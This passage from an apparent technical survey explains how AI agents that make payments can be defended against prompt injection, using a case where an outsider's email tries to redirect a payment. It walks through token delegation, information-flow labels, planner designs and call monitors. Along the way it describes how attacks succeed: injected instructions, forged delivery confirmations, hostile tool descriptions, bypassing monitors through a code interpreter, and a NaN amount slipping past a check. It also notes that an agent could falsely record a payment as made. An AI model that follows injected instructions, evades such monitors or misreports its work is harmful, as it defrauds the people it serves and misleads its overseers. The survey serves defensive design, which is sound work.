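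An exchange also does not closely link the old token to the new one, so revoking Dana's original token does not, in general, cancel the bank's token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving and validating the path through successive exchanges. The draft proposes six ways to do so, which differ partly in how much of the path they disclose.

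### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way of connecting agents to tools that other parties run. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in its 28 July version, applies OAuth to these connections. If the payment tool is an MCP server, it rejects a first call that has no token and directs the assistant's client software to its authorization server. The client sends Dana's browser there. After Dana approves, the client receives a code and exchanges it for a token.

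Two checks prevent one party from being mistaken for another. The client must name the intended MCP server in its authorization and token requests, and that server must reject any token issued for another service. The client also records which authorization server it chose. If the reply names an issuer, the client must compare it with the recorded server before sending the code anywhere. This protects against a hostile authorization server that tries to collect a code issued by an honest one.

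Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from passing the client's token to another service. If the payment tool calls the bank, it needs a separate token from the bank's own authorization server. It could obtain one that names Dana, or it could use its own service account. If it uses the service account, the bank receives the same login for everyone at the firm, even when every check between the assistant and the payment tool succeeds. The bank then can't apply Dana's limit, so the payment tool has to apply it.

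Authorization is optional in MCP. Tools that communicate with the client through a local program's standard input and output should not use MCP's authorization process and should instead take their credentials from their environment, where the credential can be a static key. A firm therefore can't assume that an MCP tool can identify who is making a request.

The rules for extending permission also make it harder to keep tokens narrow. When a token does not cover an operation, the server can reply with the scopes the operation needs. The client then requests those scopes together with all the ones it requested before, so that it keeps permissions it may need again. Tabata (2026) presents this in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* as a clarification that helps with long tasks. It avoids repeated sign-ins, but an assistant that checks the calendar, edits a supplier record and then makes a payment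 can end the day with a token that covers all three. A firm that wants one token per task has to start a new authorization for each task.

### Authority along a chain of agents

Suppose one agent reads Dana's request and hands the payment to a second. Let A₀ be the set of calls that Dana may order, and let Aᵢ be the set that the credential of the *i*-th agent permits. The condition for a safe chain is that every hand-over satisfies

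Aᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Aᵢ.

Each agent's authority must be contained in the authority of the one before. Therefore Aₙ ⊆ A₀, and the last agent can make only calls that Dana could have ordered. As with integrity levels, the proof needs only transitivity and holds however the agents behave.

The condition also catches an agent that drops a restriction. If Dana wants the payment to wait until the warehouse confirms delivery, the first agent's credential permits `pay(N, 1240)` only after that confirmation. A later credential without the restriction permits more calls than the first one does, so it breaks the condition. The violation is detectable only if the first credential records the restriction in a machine-checkable form.

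In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested a system that checks the path of a delegation but not this condition. In their simulation, an insurance claim passed from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. The system rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack, including forged senders, replayed requests and altered amounts.

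When the patient's agent delegated to the hospital's, the successful attack added permission to approve the reimbursement. The path check compared the participants and the final destination with the expected ones, but did not compare each delegation's scope with the previous one's. Donno and colleagues tested the path check alone. In the full system, an attacker would also have needed the key that protects the evidence of authorization.

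In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent had that key legitimately. It raised the authorised maximum from 120 euros to 9,000 and recalculated the cryptographic checks, and the insurer's agent accepted the result. All the parties shared one secret key, so anyone who could verify the evidence could also forge it. If the patient's agent had signed the original limit with its own private key, the hospital's agent could not have changed the limit without invalidating the signature.

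**Tokens that can only be narrowed.** Another remedy that Donno and colleagues mention is the macaroon, a token format from 2014. It uses a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that nobody can compute without the key. The payment service has a secret key *K* and issues a token with the code σ₀ = MAC(*K*, *id*). To add restriction *c*₁, such as "account N only", the holder computes σ₁ = MAC(σ₀, *c*₁) and passes on the restriction together with σ₁, but not σ₀. The next holder can add *c*₂ in the same way:

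σ₂ = MAC(σ₁, *c*₂).

To remove *c*₁, that holder would need σ₀, which nobody can feasibly recover from σ₁. The payment service starts from *K*, recomputes the whole sequence and tests the call against every restriction. If Cᵢ₊₁ is the set of calls that the new restriction allows, then Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ ∩ Cᵢ₊₁. This intersection is always a subset of Aᵢ, so the condition holds automatically.

The IETF draft *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (March 2026) applies this idea to agents by limiting tokens to particular tools and argument values. Its author knew of no OAuth standard that both cryptographically enforces narrowing along a chain and lets a service verify the chain offline.

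*AIP* (2026) proposes another format, the Agent Identity Protocol, in which each hand-over adds a block to the token. Tallam reports that the protocol rejected all 600 attack attempts in its evaluation and took 0.049 milliseconds to verify a token. The evaluation ran on a single machine, so it gives little evidence of performance in a large deployment. By default, the protocol lets an agent sign the record of its own completed work, so an agent that failed to pay Northwind could still sign a record that it had paid.

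Containment applies to each credential separately, so it does not limit the total. An agent with authority to spend 5,000 euros could give each of two helpers a credential for 5,000. Both credentials satisfy containment, but together the helpers can spend 10,000. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a signed limit on how many helpers an agent may appoint, with a counter for each parent. To cap total spending, the payment service would have to keep a running total for Dana's original order.

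### Proofs about delegation protocols

The containment proof assumes that nobody can forge or alter a credential in transit. Proving that a protocol achieves this is harder. *AITH* (Chen, April 2026) presents one protocol with such proofs, the AI Trust Handshake, which Tallam's paper also discusses. The user signs a delegation certificate once, and software then puts each operation through six checks, which enforce fixed limits and rate limits and determine when to ask a person. If the user withdraws the certificate, the protocol is designed to notify the other parties within a second.

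Chen verified five security theorems with Tamarin, the protocol-checking program whose templates supplied the grades of agreement described earlier. The proofs use the Dolev–Yao model, in which the attacker controls the whole network. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) explains that Tamarin considers every possible trace, with no limit on the number of protocol runs, and that the attacker can build new messages from anything it has seen. In this model, the attacker cannot exploit weaknesses in the cryptographic algorithms or measure how long operations take. The theorems are about a model of the protocol, so applying them to running code requires a further proof that the code follows the model.

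In Chen's simulation of 100,000 operations, 79.5% ran without human involvement, 6.1% went to a person and 14.4% were blocked. These shares depend on the operations simulated and the limits in force, so they do not measure the success rate against attacks.

A Dolev–Yao attacker tampers with messages between programs, whereas the outsider in Dana's case only has to send an email. If the model follows the email's instructions, the assistant itself makes the call with a genuine certificate. A protocol proof can show that the certificate came from Dana and that the call stayed within the certificate's limits, but not why the assistant made the call.

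Kasselman and colleagues treat short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, but Tallam cites a proof by Parakhin that this works badly for fast agents. An agent that makes *v* calls per second with a token lasting *T* seconds can make up to about *v* × *T* calls after the user withdraws permission. At ten calls per second, a one-minute token allows 600. If the agent must instead renew its permission after every *n* calls, it can make at most *n* calls after the withdrawal, however fast it runs. For payments, the firm can set *n* to 1.

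*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* lists the components that must be trusted for its checks to work: the software that observes and signs the agents' outputs, that software's private key, the registry of approved operators and the program that verifies the records. It assumes that the agents themselves may be malicious, which is sensible for language models. But because the checks rely on the registry, an error in it could lead them to accept a signature from an unapproved operator.

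### A valid token on the wrong call

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to pay Northwind once the goods arrive, and the token permits one payment of up to 5,000 euros to account N. Nobody has encoded the delivery condition, so the model must judge whether it has been met. On one day, the warehouse's record shows that the goods have arrived. On another, an outsider's email falsely claims that they have. In both cases, the model outputs `pay(N, 1240)` and the host attaches the same token.

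A check that uses only the token and the call must give the same answer whether the payment followed from Dana's request or from the email, because its inputs are identical in both cases. The token's issuer, audience, scope and expiry are all correct. It proves that Dana authorised the assistant to make such a payment, but it doesn't record what prompted this one. Narrower tokens reduce what an outsider can achieve, but the outsider can still influence whatever is left for the model to decide.

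The firm could ask Dana to approve each payment. Kasselman and colleagues say that a click in the assistant's own window is not enough, and that the authorization server must turn the approval into a grant that other services can verify. The server could send the request to an app on Dana's phone. The grant ties Dana to the particular call, although they acknowledge in their draft that the existing protocol is poorly suited to an agent that needs approval in the middle of a task. Dana would also have to check the delivery personally, which the assistant was partly meant to make unnecessary.

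Surapani and colleagues describe the missing information as a second graph, the provenance graph, which records where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. Credentials can establish the first, the delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom. In their account, a decision about a tool call has to use both graphs.

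## Tracking which inputs shaped a call

The host attaches the same credential to a payment whether Dana's request or a stranger's email led to it. To tell these cases apart, the host needs a record of what the model had read when it produced the call. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, keeps such a record by attaching a label to each piece of data and copying the label to everything derived from that data. A check before each tool call can then use these labels, without judging what a text means or how it affected the model.

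### Trusted, untrusted and the join

The simplest integrity labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with the ordering T ⊑ U. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", so trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. A higher label means more restrictions, which is the opposite of the 2023 security levels, where a higher level meant more trust.

Data derived from several sources takes the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at or above all of them:

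T ⊔ T = T,  T ⊔ U = U,  U ⊔ U = U.

One untrusted input therefore makes the whole result untrusted. The same method works with finer labels. Costa and colleagues describe labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data, with set union as the join. A note based on Dana's request and Northwind's invoice would carry the label {Dana, Northwind}, and the firm could restrict `pay` to data that only accounts staff could have written.

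### Dana's request in a labelled loop

In 2025, Costa and colleagues at Microsoft presented FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), a planner that tracks such labels. They start from a simple labelled version of the agent loop, which works as follows:

- The host keeps a context label, which is the join of the labels of all messages so far. The system message and the user's request normally start as trusted.
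- Everything the model outputs takes the context label. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context the model used, so all of them count.
- A tool call has one label for the choice of tool and one for each argument. A consequential call, such as a payment, runs only if the join of all these labels is T.
- A tool's result takes the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on any stored data the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have changed in storage takes the same label.

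Dana's request then runs like this:

| Step | Label of the call | Label of the result | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana asks for the payment | – | – | T |
| `read_inbox()` | T | U | U |
| `find_supplier("Northwind")` | U | U | U |
| `pay(N, 1240)` | U | Refused | U |

The emails are untrusted, so the context becomes untrusted as soon as they enter it. The supplier lookup still runs because it is not consequential. Its result, account N, is labelled U even though it comes from the firm's own records, because the outsider's email could have influenced which supplier the model looked up. The host then refuses the payment, although Dana asked for it and every detail is correct. It would refuse `pay(X, 1240)` for the same reason.

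This repeats the low-water-mark policy of 1977 and has the same drawback. But labels apply to individual pieces of data, so the host can keep untrusted data out of the context.

### P* and the 2023 rule

Costa and colleagues express the aim informally as a policy called P*, under which a tool call is safe if the model generated it "based on inputs from trusted sources". P* concerns what the model had read when it wrote the call, unlike Definition C.2 by Glukhov and colleagues, which concerns who passed on the instruction.

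In the run above, C.2 alone would allow both the correct payment and the payment to the outsider, while P* forbids both. P* is closer to C.3, which limits reading, but P* allows the reading and restricts which calls may follow it.

P* is also looser than the rule in one respect, because it does not test authority. FIDES treats all user messages as trusted, so a payment requested by the intern satisfies P*. Suppose a colleague in the warehouse writes "pay Northwind another 500 euros" in a calendar that only staff can edit. The calendar is trusted, so a payment based on that note also satisfies P*, even though the colleague has no right to order it. An integrity label records that no outsider could have written a text, but not whether its writer may give orders. A system that uses P* still needs the *auth* test from the correspondence formula and credentials that identify the user.

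### Results the planner does not read

FIDES keeps the context trusted by storing untrusted results in variables. When `read_inbox` returns the emails, the host saves them in its own memory and gives the planner's model only a name, such as `#inbox`. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the host substitutes the contents just before the call. If Dana asks the assistant to forward the morning's emails to a colleague, the model can write `send_message(colleague, #inbox)` without the emails entering its context.

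The host hides only data that would raise the context label. It can label each field of a structured result separately. For example, the planner may see when an email arrived, because the firm's own server recorded the time, while the subject and body stay in variables.

Dana's payment requires more than forwarding, because somebody has to find the total in the invoice. FIDES uses a second model for this, following a pattern that Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. In FIDES, the quarantined model's answer goes into another variable, labelled with everything it was derived from:

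1. `read_inbox()` returns `#inbox`, which is untrusted and stays out of the context.
2. `find_supplier("Northwind")` returns account N. The context is still trusted, so N is trusted too, and the planner can see it.
3. `query_llm("total of today's Northwind invoice", #inbox)` returns `#total`, which is untrusted and stays out of the context.
4. The planner outputs `pay(N, #total)`.

An instruction in the outsider's email could still make the quarantined model report the total as 9,999. As *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out, separating the two models does not by itself protect the data that passes between them. But the outsider can change only the contents of `#total`, and cannot make the planner call a different tool or choose a different account.

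### A separate requirement for each argument

The check described above would still refuse `pay(N, #total)`, because `#total` is untrusted. But removing the check on arguments would allow unsafe calls. Suppose the planner mistakenly asks the quarantined model for the account as well as the total, and then outputs `pay(#account, #total)`. The planner has read only trusted text, so the choice of call is trusted and P* is satisfied. But if the quarantined model took the account from the outsider's email, the money goes to X.

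Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with a policy of this looser kind. For the tool that sends money, the policy checked the label on the choice of call but not the labels on the arguments. This prevents an email from starting a payment but not from redirecting one that the user requested.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the policy with a separate limit for each part of the call. Let ℓ be the label on the choice of tool *f*, and ℓᵢ the label on argument *i*. The call may run if

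ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every *i*,

where each π is the highest label the firm accepts in that position. For `pay`, the firm could require T for the choice of call and for the account, and accept U for the amount. It could then add an ordinary check on the number, so that an untrusted amount must be below 2,000 euros. Five calls show the effect:

| Call | Choice of call | Account | Amount | Outcome |
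|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pay(N, 1240)`, after the planner read the inbox | U | U | U | Refused |
| `pay(#account, #total)` | T | U | U | Refused |
| `pay(N, #total)`, with a total of 1,240 | T | T | U | Runs |
| `pay(N, #total)`, with a total of 4,900 | T | T | U | Refused |
| `pay(N, 4900)`, with the figure from Dana's request | T | T | T | Runs |

The cap is a form of endorsement, because the firm has decided in advance to accept a number from an email as an amount if it is small. As with the prompt templates, a forged invoice can still make the firm overpay Northwind, up to the cap.

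Developers can already use parts of this scheme. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental version of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework, where a developer marks each tool as accepting or refusing untrusted input. That setting applies to the whole tool, so `pay` cannot accept Northwind's total, which is untrusted, without also accepting the outsider's account. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a more precise prototype that attaches labels to individual arguments in the metadata of MCP calls, so a policy can use each argument's label.

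### Yes-or-no answers and short lists

The four-step run assumes that an invoice has arrived. If it might not have arrived, the planner has to find out from the untrusted inbox before it decides whether to pay.

FIDES lets the planner restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer. The software that generates the answer blocks any token that would break the required form, so a question with a yes-or-no answer cannot return a sentence. The label then records the type of the answer as well as its integrity. Types have their own ordering, by how much information they can carry:

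yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

A firm can allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer into the planner's context while keeping out untrusted free text. To check for an invoice from Northwind dated today, the planner sends a yes-or-no query, opens the variable containing the answer, and continues or stops. An outsider has at most one bit of influence at that point, which is too little to carry an account number or an instruction. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this technically breaks P*, because the planner's context now includes something that an untrusted source influenced. Allowing the answer in is another endorsement, justified by the answer's small size. They left restricted answers out of the version they tested because most of the test tasks did not need them.

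Even a one-bit answer can release a large payment. If the payment has to wait for delivery, as in the earlier example, a forged confirmation can change the quarantined model's answer from no to yes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering, because untrusted data selects among branches that the plan already contains. The number of bits limits how many outcomes an outsider can choose between, but not how harmful the worst of them is. When the answer decides whether the firm pays, the firm would do better to take it from the warehouse's own records.

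### Plans made before the assistant reads the mail

FIDES chooses its next step after each tool result, whereas another group of designs fixes the whole plan from the user's request before any tool has returned anything.

The best known is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and sends untrusted text to a quarantined model when the program requires it. For Dana's request, the program might be:

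```
emails = read_inbox()
supplier = find_supplier("Northwind")
total = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Total of today's Northwind invoice: {emails}", Amount)
pay(supplier.account, total)
```

No email can add a line to this program, because the model finished writing it before the interpreter ran `read_inbox`. An email can still change the value of `total`. CaMeL therefore attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

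The tags matter when the privileged model writes a poor program. If it had taken the account from the emails instead of the supplier record, the program would run exactly as planned and pay the outsider. The policy can block the payment because the tag stays with the value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reproduces the design in a small formal language. In one of its examples, the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email, and the address remains untrusted when it reaches the mail tool. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* discusses gaps in the tracking in CaMeL's actual interpreter.

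A fixed program also allows some checks before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, an extension that translates the program into a finite set of states and searches every path through them. One of their rules for payments is:

AG( call_send_money → ¬( recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted ) )

Here AG means "in every state on every path", and a tainted value is one derived from an untrusted source. The rule would reject the program above because the total comes from an email. The firm could remove the condition on the amount and leave the 2,000-euro cap to CaMeL's check at run time, when the number is known. If a program breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends the path that broke it back to the privileged model, which can try to repair the program before any money moves.

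**Planning without the tool descriptions.** CaMeL and FIDES assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Li, Mallick and colleagues drop that assumption in *ACE*. They attacked an earlier system, IsolateGPT, with a fare-calculating app whose description included an instruction to leave out a competitor, and the planner left it out.

ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) avoids this by planning without information about the installed apps. A model uses only the user's request to invent abstract apps, each with a name, a description and a specified form for its inputs and outputs. For Dana, these might be an invoice reader, a supplier lookup and a payment sender. The model then writes a program that uses these apps. Another model then decides which installed apps can stand in for each abstract one. It considers each pair of abstract and installed apps separately, so one installed app's description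 cannot affect the decision about another.

ACE then checks the completed plan against a set of ordered labels. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a plan loads a user's bank details and emails them, but the email app has clearance only for personal data, not financial data. ACE rejects the plan without running it. If a plan passes, each app runs in its own container and receives only the data it needs.

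The matching phase still relies on app descriptions written by strangers. A hostile app that convincingly describes itself as a payment sender could be matched to Dana's request and given the account and amount. Li and colleagues saw an innocent version of this in their tests, when an app that the benchmark classed as the attacker's ran three times in 2,000 trials because its description suited the task. ACE prevents such an app from changing the plan, but the firm still has to decide which payment apps to install.

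### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Costa and colleagues divide tasks according to whether anyone could plan them in advance. Let *D* be the set of datastores that the task might start from, and let ⟦t⟧(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve task *t* when it starts from datastore *d*, leaving out queries to the model. The task is data-independent if

⋂ ⟦t⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*.

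A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of actions completes it whatever the data contains, and data-dependent otherwise. The sequence may refer to data by a variable's name, so "forward the top three emails" is data-independent even though the emails differ every day.

Whether Dana's request is data-independent depends on what *D* includes. If every inbox in *D* contains one invoice from Northwind, the four-step sequence always works. If some inboxes contain none, no single sequence works for all of them, and the planner needs the yes-or-no answer. If Dana instead writes "deal with whatever Northwind has sent", the emails determine which tools the assistant must use and how often.

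A plan fixed in advance can include branches for cases the planner foresees, but it cannot handle a request whose steps appear only in the untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this a fundamental limitation of strictly separating planning from data. FIDES can open the emails and continue, but doing so makes its context untrusted, and the host then refuses any payment.

How much this matters depends on the task. Costa and colleagues classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo and found that about 5% of those involving email, calendars and files were data-dependent, compared with about 44% of the banking tasks, where a mistake would cost money. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

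*Trident* (2026) also distinguishes partial from full dependence. The request "Deal with Northwind's email about last week's delivery, and pay from the main account" leaves the steps open but fixes the sender, the subject and the account, so a policy can reject tool calls that don't fit those limits. "Do what this email says" is the unlimited delegation discussed earlier. The paper argues that no policy can always separate the user's intent from an attacker's in that case, so tracking labels more accurately would not help.

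### How over-labelling blocks everything

In a labelled loop, joins can turn trusted data into untrusted data but never the reverse. Once the planner has read one untrusted text, the context label therefore stays at U for the rest of the run. Microsoft lists this among the limitations of its Agent Framework version.

Ordinary programs have a milder form of this problem. If an untrusted condition decides which branch runs, everything done inside that branch becomes untrusted, but the branch eventually ends. *Trident* points out that an agent has no such end point if it replans after every result, because each later decision depends on everything it has read.

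The labels also spread through storage. Suppose that, after reading the morning's emails, the assistant updates the "last contacted" date in Northwind's supplier record. The call came from an untrusted context, so whatever the tool may have changed becomes untrusted. If the firm labels whole records, account N becomes untrusted too. When Dana asks for a payment in a fresh session the next day, the lookup returns an untrusted account and the host blocks the payment. Over some weeks, ordinary use could make most of the supplier records unusable, even if no attack occurs.

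*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for the end state, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents can become unusable without safe, automated rules for relaxing labels.

The firm can slow the spread by labelling each field separately, so that the update affects only the date and account N stays trusted. The host can also label the model's output less cautiously. Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the few messages that influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response can carry a lower label because the model did not read the rest. The method helps only when the untrusted messages are not needed for the response. The amount of Northwind's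 invoice is needed, so the email containing it would have to stay.

Microsoft is also considering labels that weaken when the host condenses a long conversation. This is riskier, because a summary is no more trustworthy than the original text and can preserve the outsider's account number and even the instruction to use it.

Blocked tasks give developers a reason to label less, which can let attacks through. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If nobody labels `read_inbox`, the outsider's email enters as trusted text and passes every later check. Costa and colleagues labelled a field in AgentDojo as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That gives a clear baseline for an experiment, but a firm doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

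### Planning with the labels in view

In FIDES, the planner's model is not given the policies that the host enforces, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and the host may then refuse its next call. Kolluri and colleagues built a version called Prudentia that gives the model a description of each tool's policy and the label of its own context. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why this is necessary and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

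When Prudentia needs to read untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse the text first. Suppose an email lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential call. If the planner opens the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each of the ten calls. If the user endorses the email, the host relabels it as trusted and the planner completes all ten jobs without further approval. If no consequential calls will follow, the planner can open untrusted text without asking for endorsement.

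Prudentia thus replaces several narrow decisions with one broad one. An approval request for `pay(X, 1240)` shows Dana the account, whereas a request to endorse an email shows a text that may contain invisible characters. If Dana endorses the email, everything in it is treated as Dana's own instructions. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for secrecy labels, because whether private information should be released depends so much on the situation. The same argument applies to integrity. Dana may be happy for an email to supply a list of invoices to pay, but not the bank accounts. For payments, it would be safer to endorse an email only for a particular argument.

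### A budget for what the planner may learn

*Trident* tracks influence on the planner's decisions by counting bits instead of using labels. Its planner never reads untrusted text and receives information about it only through questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Each answer counts as log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the number of possible answers. An administrator sets an influence budget, β, for these answers. A second budget, σ, covers what the planner can infer from the success or failure of a call or query when that outcome depends on hidden data.

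For Dana's request, the planner might check whether the inbox contains an invoice and which of three suppliers on file sent it. The answers carry 1 bit and about 1.58 bits. The invoice total stays in a hidden variable and adds no bits. Whatever the outsider writes, the planner can receive only one of six combinations of answers. It can then make further queries, so *Trident* suits many tasks that fixed plans cannot handle.

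A third model writes the payment policy from Dana's request and the firm's standing rules before the assistant reads any email. In the paper's version of this case, the policy allows one payment below a cap, to an account from a trusted supplier record. The amount may come from the invoice. The permission expires once the planner has used it, so if an email asks for a second payment, the call fails unless the user approves it.

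The planner's decisions carry no labels, so they cannot accumulate restrictions as they do in FIDES. Restrictions can still build up on stored data, because *Trident* treats anything that earlier agent tasks wrote as untrusted when a new task begins. An assistant that edits supplier records could therefore become unable to use them in later tasks.

An attacker can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions when the trusted inputs, random choices and user's decisions are held fixed. If both budgets are zero, only one sequence is possible, so the emails cannot affect the plan. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow about a million sequences, and the median run on the paper's benchmark used 19 to 26 bits of influence. The main experiments set the budgets too high to stop anything, and *Trident* attributes the protection they measured to the hidden text, the payment policies and the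 user's review. Even a small budget gives the attacker some choice over what the planner does, so the firm is protected only if the policy refuses every harmful call the attacker could choose.

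## Checking each call before the tool runs

Labels, influence budgets and credentials supply facts about a call. A reference monitor compares those facts with a policy and must stop `pay(X, 1240)` before the money leaves. The idea comes from a 1972 report by James Anderson. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) lists Anderson's requirements: the monitor runs on every access, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify.

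### What a monitor has to see

Suppose Dana's assistant also has a code interpreter, and the key to the bank's interface is in a file that the interpreter can read. The model can then write a short program that pays account X without producing a `pay` call, so a monitor that inspects only `pay` calls never runs. The firm should therefore give the key only to the monitor. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor, ARM, that is the only connection between the model's client software and the server that runs the tools. Every call passes through ARM as long as nobody adds another connection.

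ARM runs in a separate process from the model to prevent tampering, and the agent cannot change ARM's policy or provenance records. To make verification practical, its designers split the decision into four layers of fixed rules that people can test one at a time. A denial from any layer stops the call. Other monitors fall short of Anderson's requirements. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* reports that its monitor resists tampering only partially and recognises actions by matching the text of a command, which an attacker can evade.

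The monitor also has to know what a call will do. The call `pay(X, 1240)` specifies its effect and target, but those of the terminal command `python3 setup.py` depend on the script. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor that runs such commands in a copy-on write layer, which keeps changes away from the original files, and records the program's requests to the operating system. The monitor then translates these requests into a few abstract actions such as reading, copying and uploading. This record is not enough to reconstruct an arbitrary program's data flow exactly, so the monitor may assume flows that did not occur. This is safer than missing a flow, but it can block harmless commands.

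A monitor placed at the tool call observes only the actions that the agent declares. *Kairos* (2026) instead places the monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, so it works whichever route the agent takes. This monitor can also hold back an effect while it decides whether to allow it, for example by keeping file changes in a staging area. Meanwhile, the agent continues as if the change had been made. If the monitor then refuses the change, it has to tell the agent so that the agent stops relying on it.

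### Permission by default

Many agents have no such monitor unless the developer adds one. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three software toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. By default, none of them checks the argument values in each call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails.

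LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model named, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the available actions and the access key's permissions, but within those restrictions it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied. Giving the model a tool therefore lets it call that tool with any well-formed arguments, including `pay(X, 1240)`.

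To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed model output to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code applied the change to a mock payment system. The audit covered particular versions of public source code, but not what Stripe's remote servers might check. The finding is therefore about defaults, and a product built on this software may be better protected, since developers can add their own checks, including human approval.

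Mellafe Zuvic's own monitor, ScopeGate, refused the identical call. It goes through five stages, none of which uses a language model. For Dana's payment they would be:

1. Scope: the policy lists `pay`.
2. Authorization: the account is on a list of verified accounts.
3. Money ceiling: the amount is a finite number between zero and the limit.
4. Idempotency: the host has supplied a key that identifies this payment, so that the payment service can recognise a repeat.
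5. Default deny: ScopeGate refuses anything that has not passed every stage, including calls that cause an error.

`pay(X, 1240)` fails at the second stage. The third stage once had a bug. An early version rejected a payment only if the amount was greater than the ceiling. The special value NaN ("not a number") is not greater than anything, so a payment of NaN passed. The corrected check requires the amount to lie inside the range. In the published algorithm, the fourth stage tests only that a key exists, so the payment service still has to refuse a key it has already used.

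The corrected version of ScopeGate blocked all 48 hand-written attempts to get past it. Mellafe Zuvic then gave another model 40 tries, telling it the reasons for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate denied them all. These tests cover only one set of tricks and one attacker on a limited budget.

This works because the outsider's email cannot change the list of verified accounts, even though it can change the account in the call. Mellafe Zuvic extends this into a strict condition that no part of the policy may come from any model's output, even when developers write the policy long before the agent runs.

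### A policy for Dana's request

A policy that allowed payments to any verified supplier would let an outsider trigger a payment to the wrong one. The policy for a single task can be narrower. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) recommend starting from what could go wrong, using a method from aviation safety. The designer lists the people affected, what they value, the losses they could suffer and the behaviour that could cause each loss, then turns the important ones into rules that software can check. The losses in Dana's office include paying the wrong account, paying too much and paying twice. Northwind would also lose out if the payment never arrived.

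Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, provide a language for writing such rules. Its vocabulary suggests five steps:

1. **List the effects.** `read_inbox` reveals mail, `find_supplier` reveals a record and `pay` moves money. The list has to be complete. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a deletion tool with fewer effects than it had, the monitor admitted a deletion that nobody had declared.
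2. **Name the resources.** The first two effects concern the inbox and Northwind's record. The payment concerns an account that the policy's author does not yet know, so the policy uses a placeholder and fixes how the monitor will fill it.
3. **Constrain the arguments.** The payment may specify only an account and an amount, and the amount must be at most 2,000 euros, the cap that the firm chose earlier for figures taken from emails.
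4. **Set quotas.** Each effect may happen once.
5. **Deny everything else.**

In a shortened form of Agenra's notation, the result is:

```
resolve supplier: find_supplier(name: "Northwind") -> account

user: [
  mail.read("inbox"),
  supplier.lookup("Northwind"),
  payment.send(@supplier) {
    args: [account, amount],
    quota: 1,
    where: { amount: range(0, 2000) }
  }
]
```

Agenra also requires a second list, the application's ceiling, and allows an effect only if both lists permit it. The firm can put Dana's standing limit of 5,000 euros in the ceiling, so that a badly written task policy cannot exceed it.

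The placeholder `@supplier` has no value at first, so no payment can match it. A successful call to `find_supplier` for Northwind sets it to account N. An email that claims to be a reply from the supplier database cannot set it, because the policy names the tool. If a later lookup returned a different account, the monitor would invalidate the placeholder for the rest of the task. The policy then gives these results:

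| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `pay(N, 1240)`, before the lookup | Denied | The placeholder is empty |
| `pay(N, 1240)`, after the lookup | Allowed | Every condition holds |
| `pay(X, 1240)` | Denied | X is not the account in the placeholder |
| `pay(N, 4900)` | Denied | The amount is outside the range |
| `pay(N, 1240)`, a second time | Denied | The first call used the quota |
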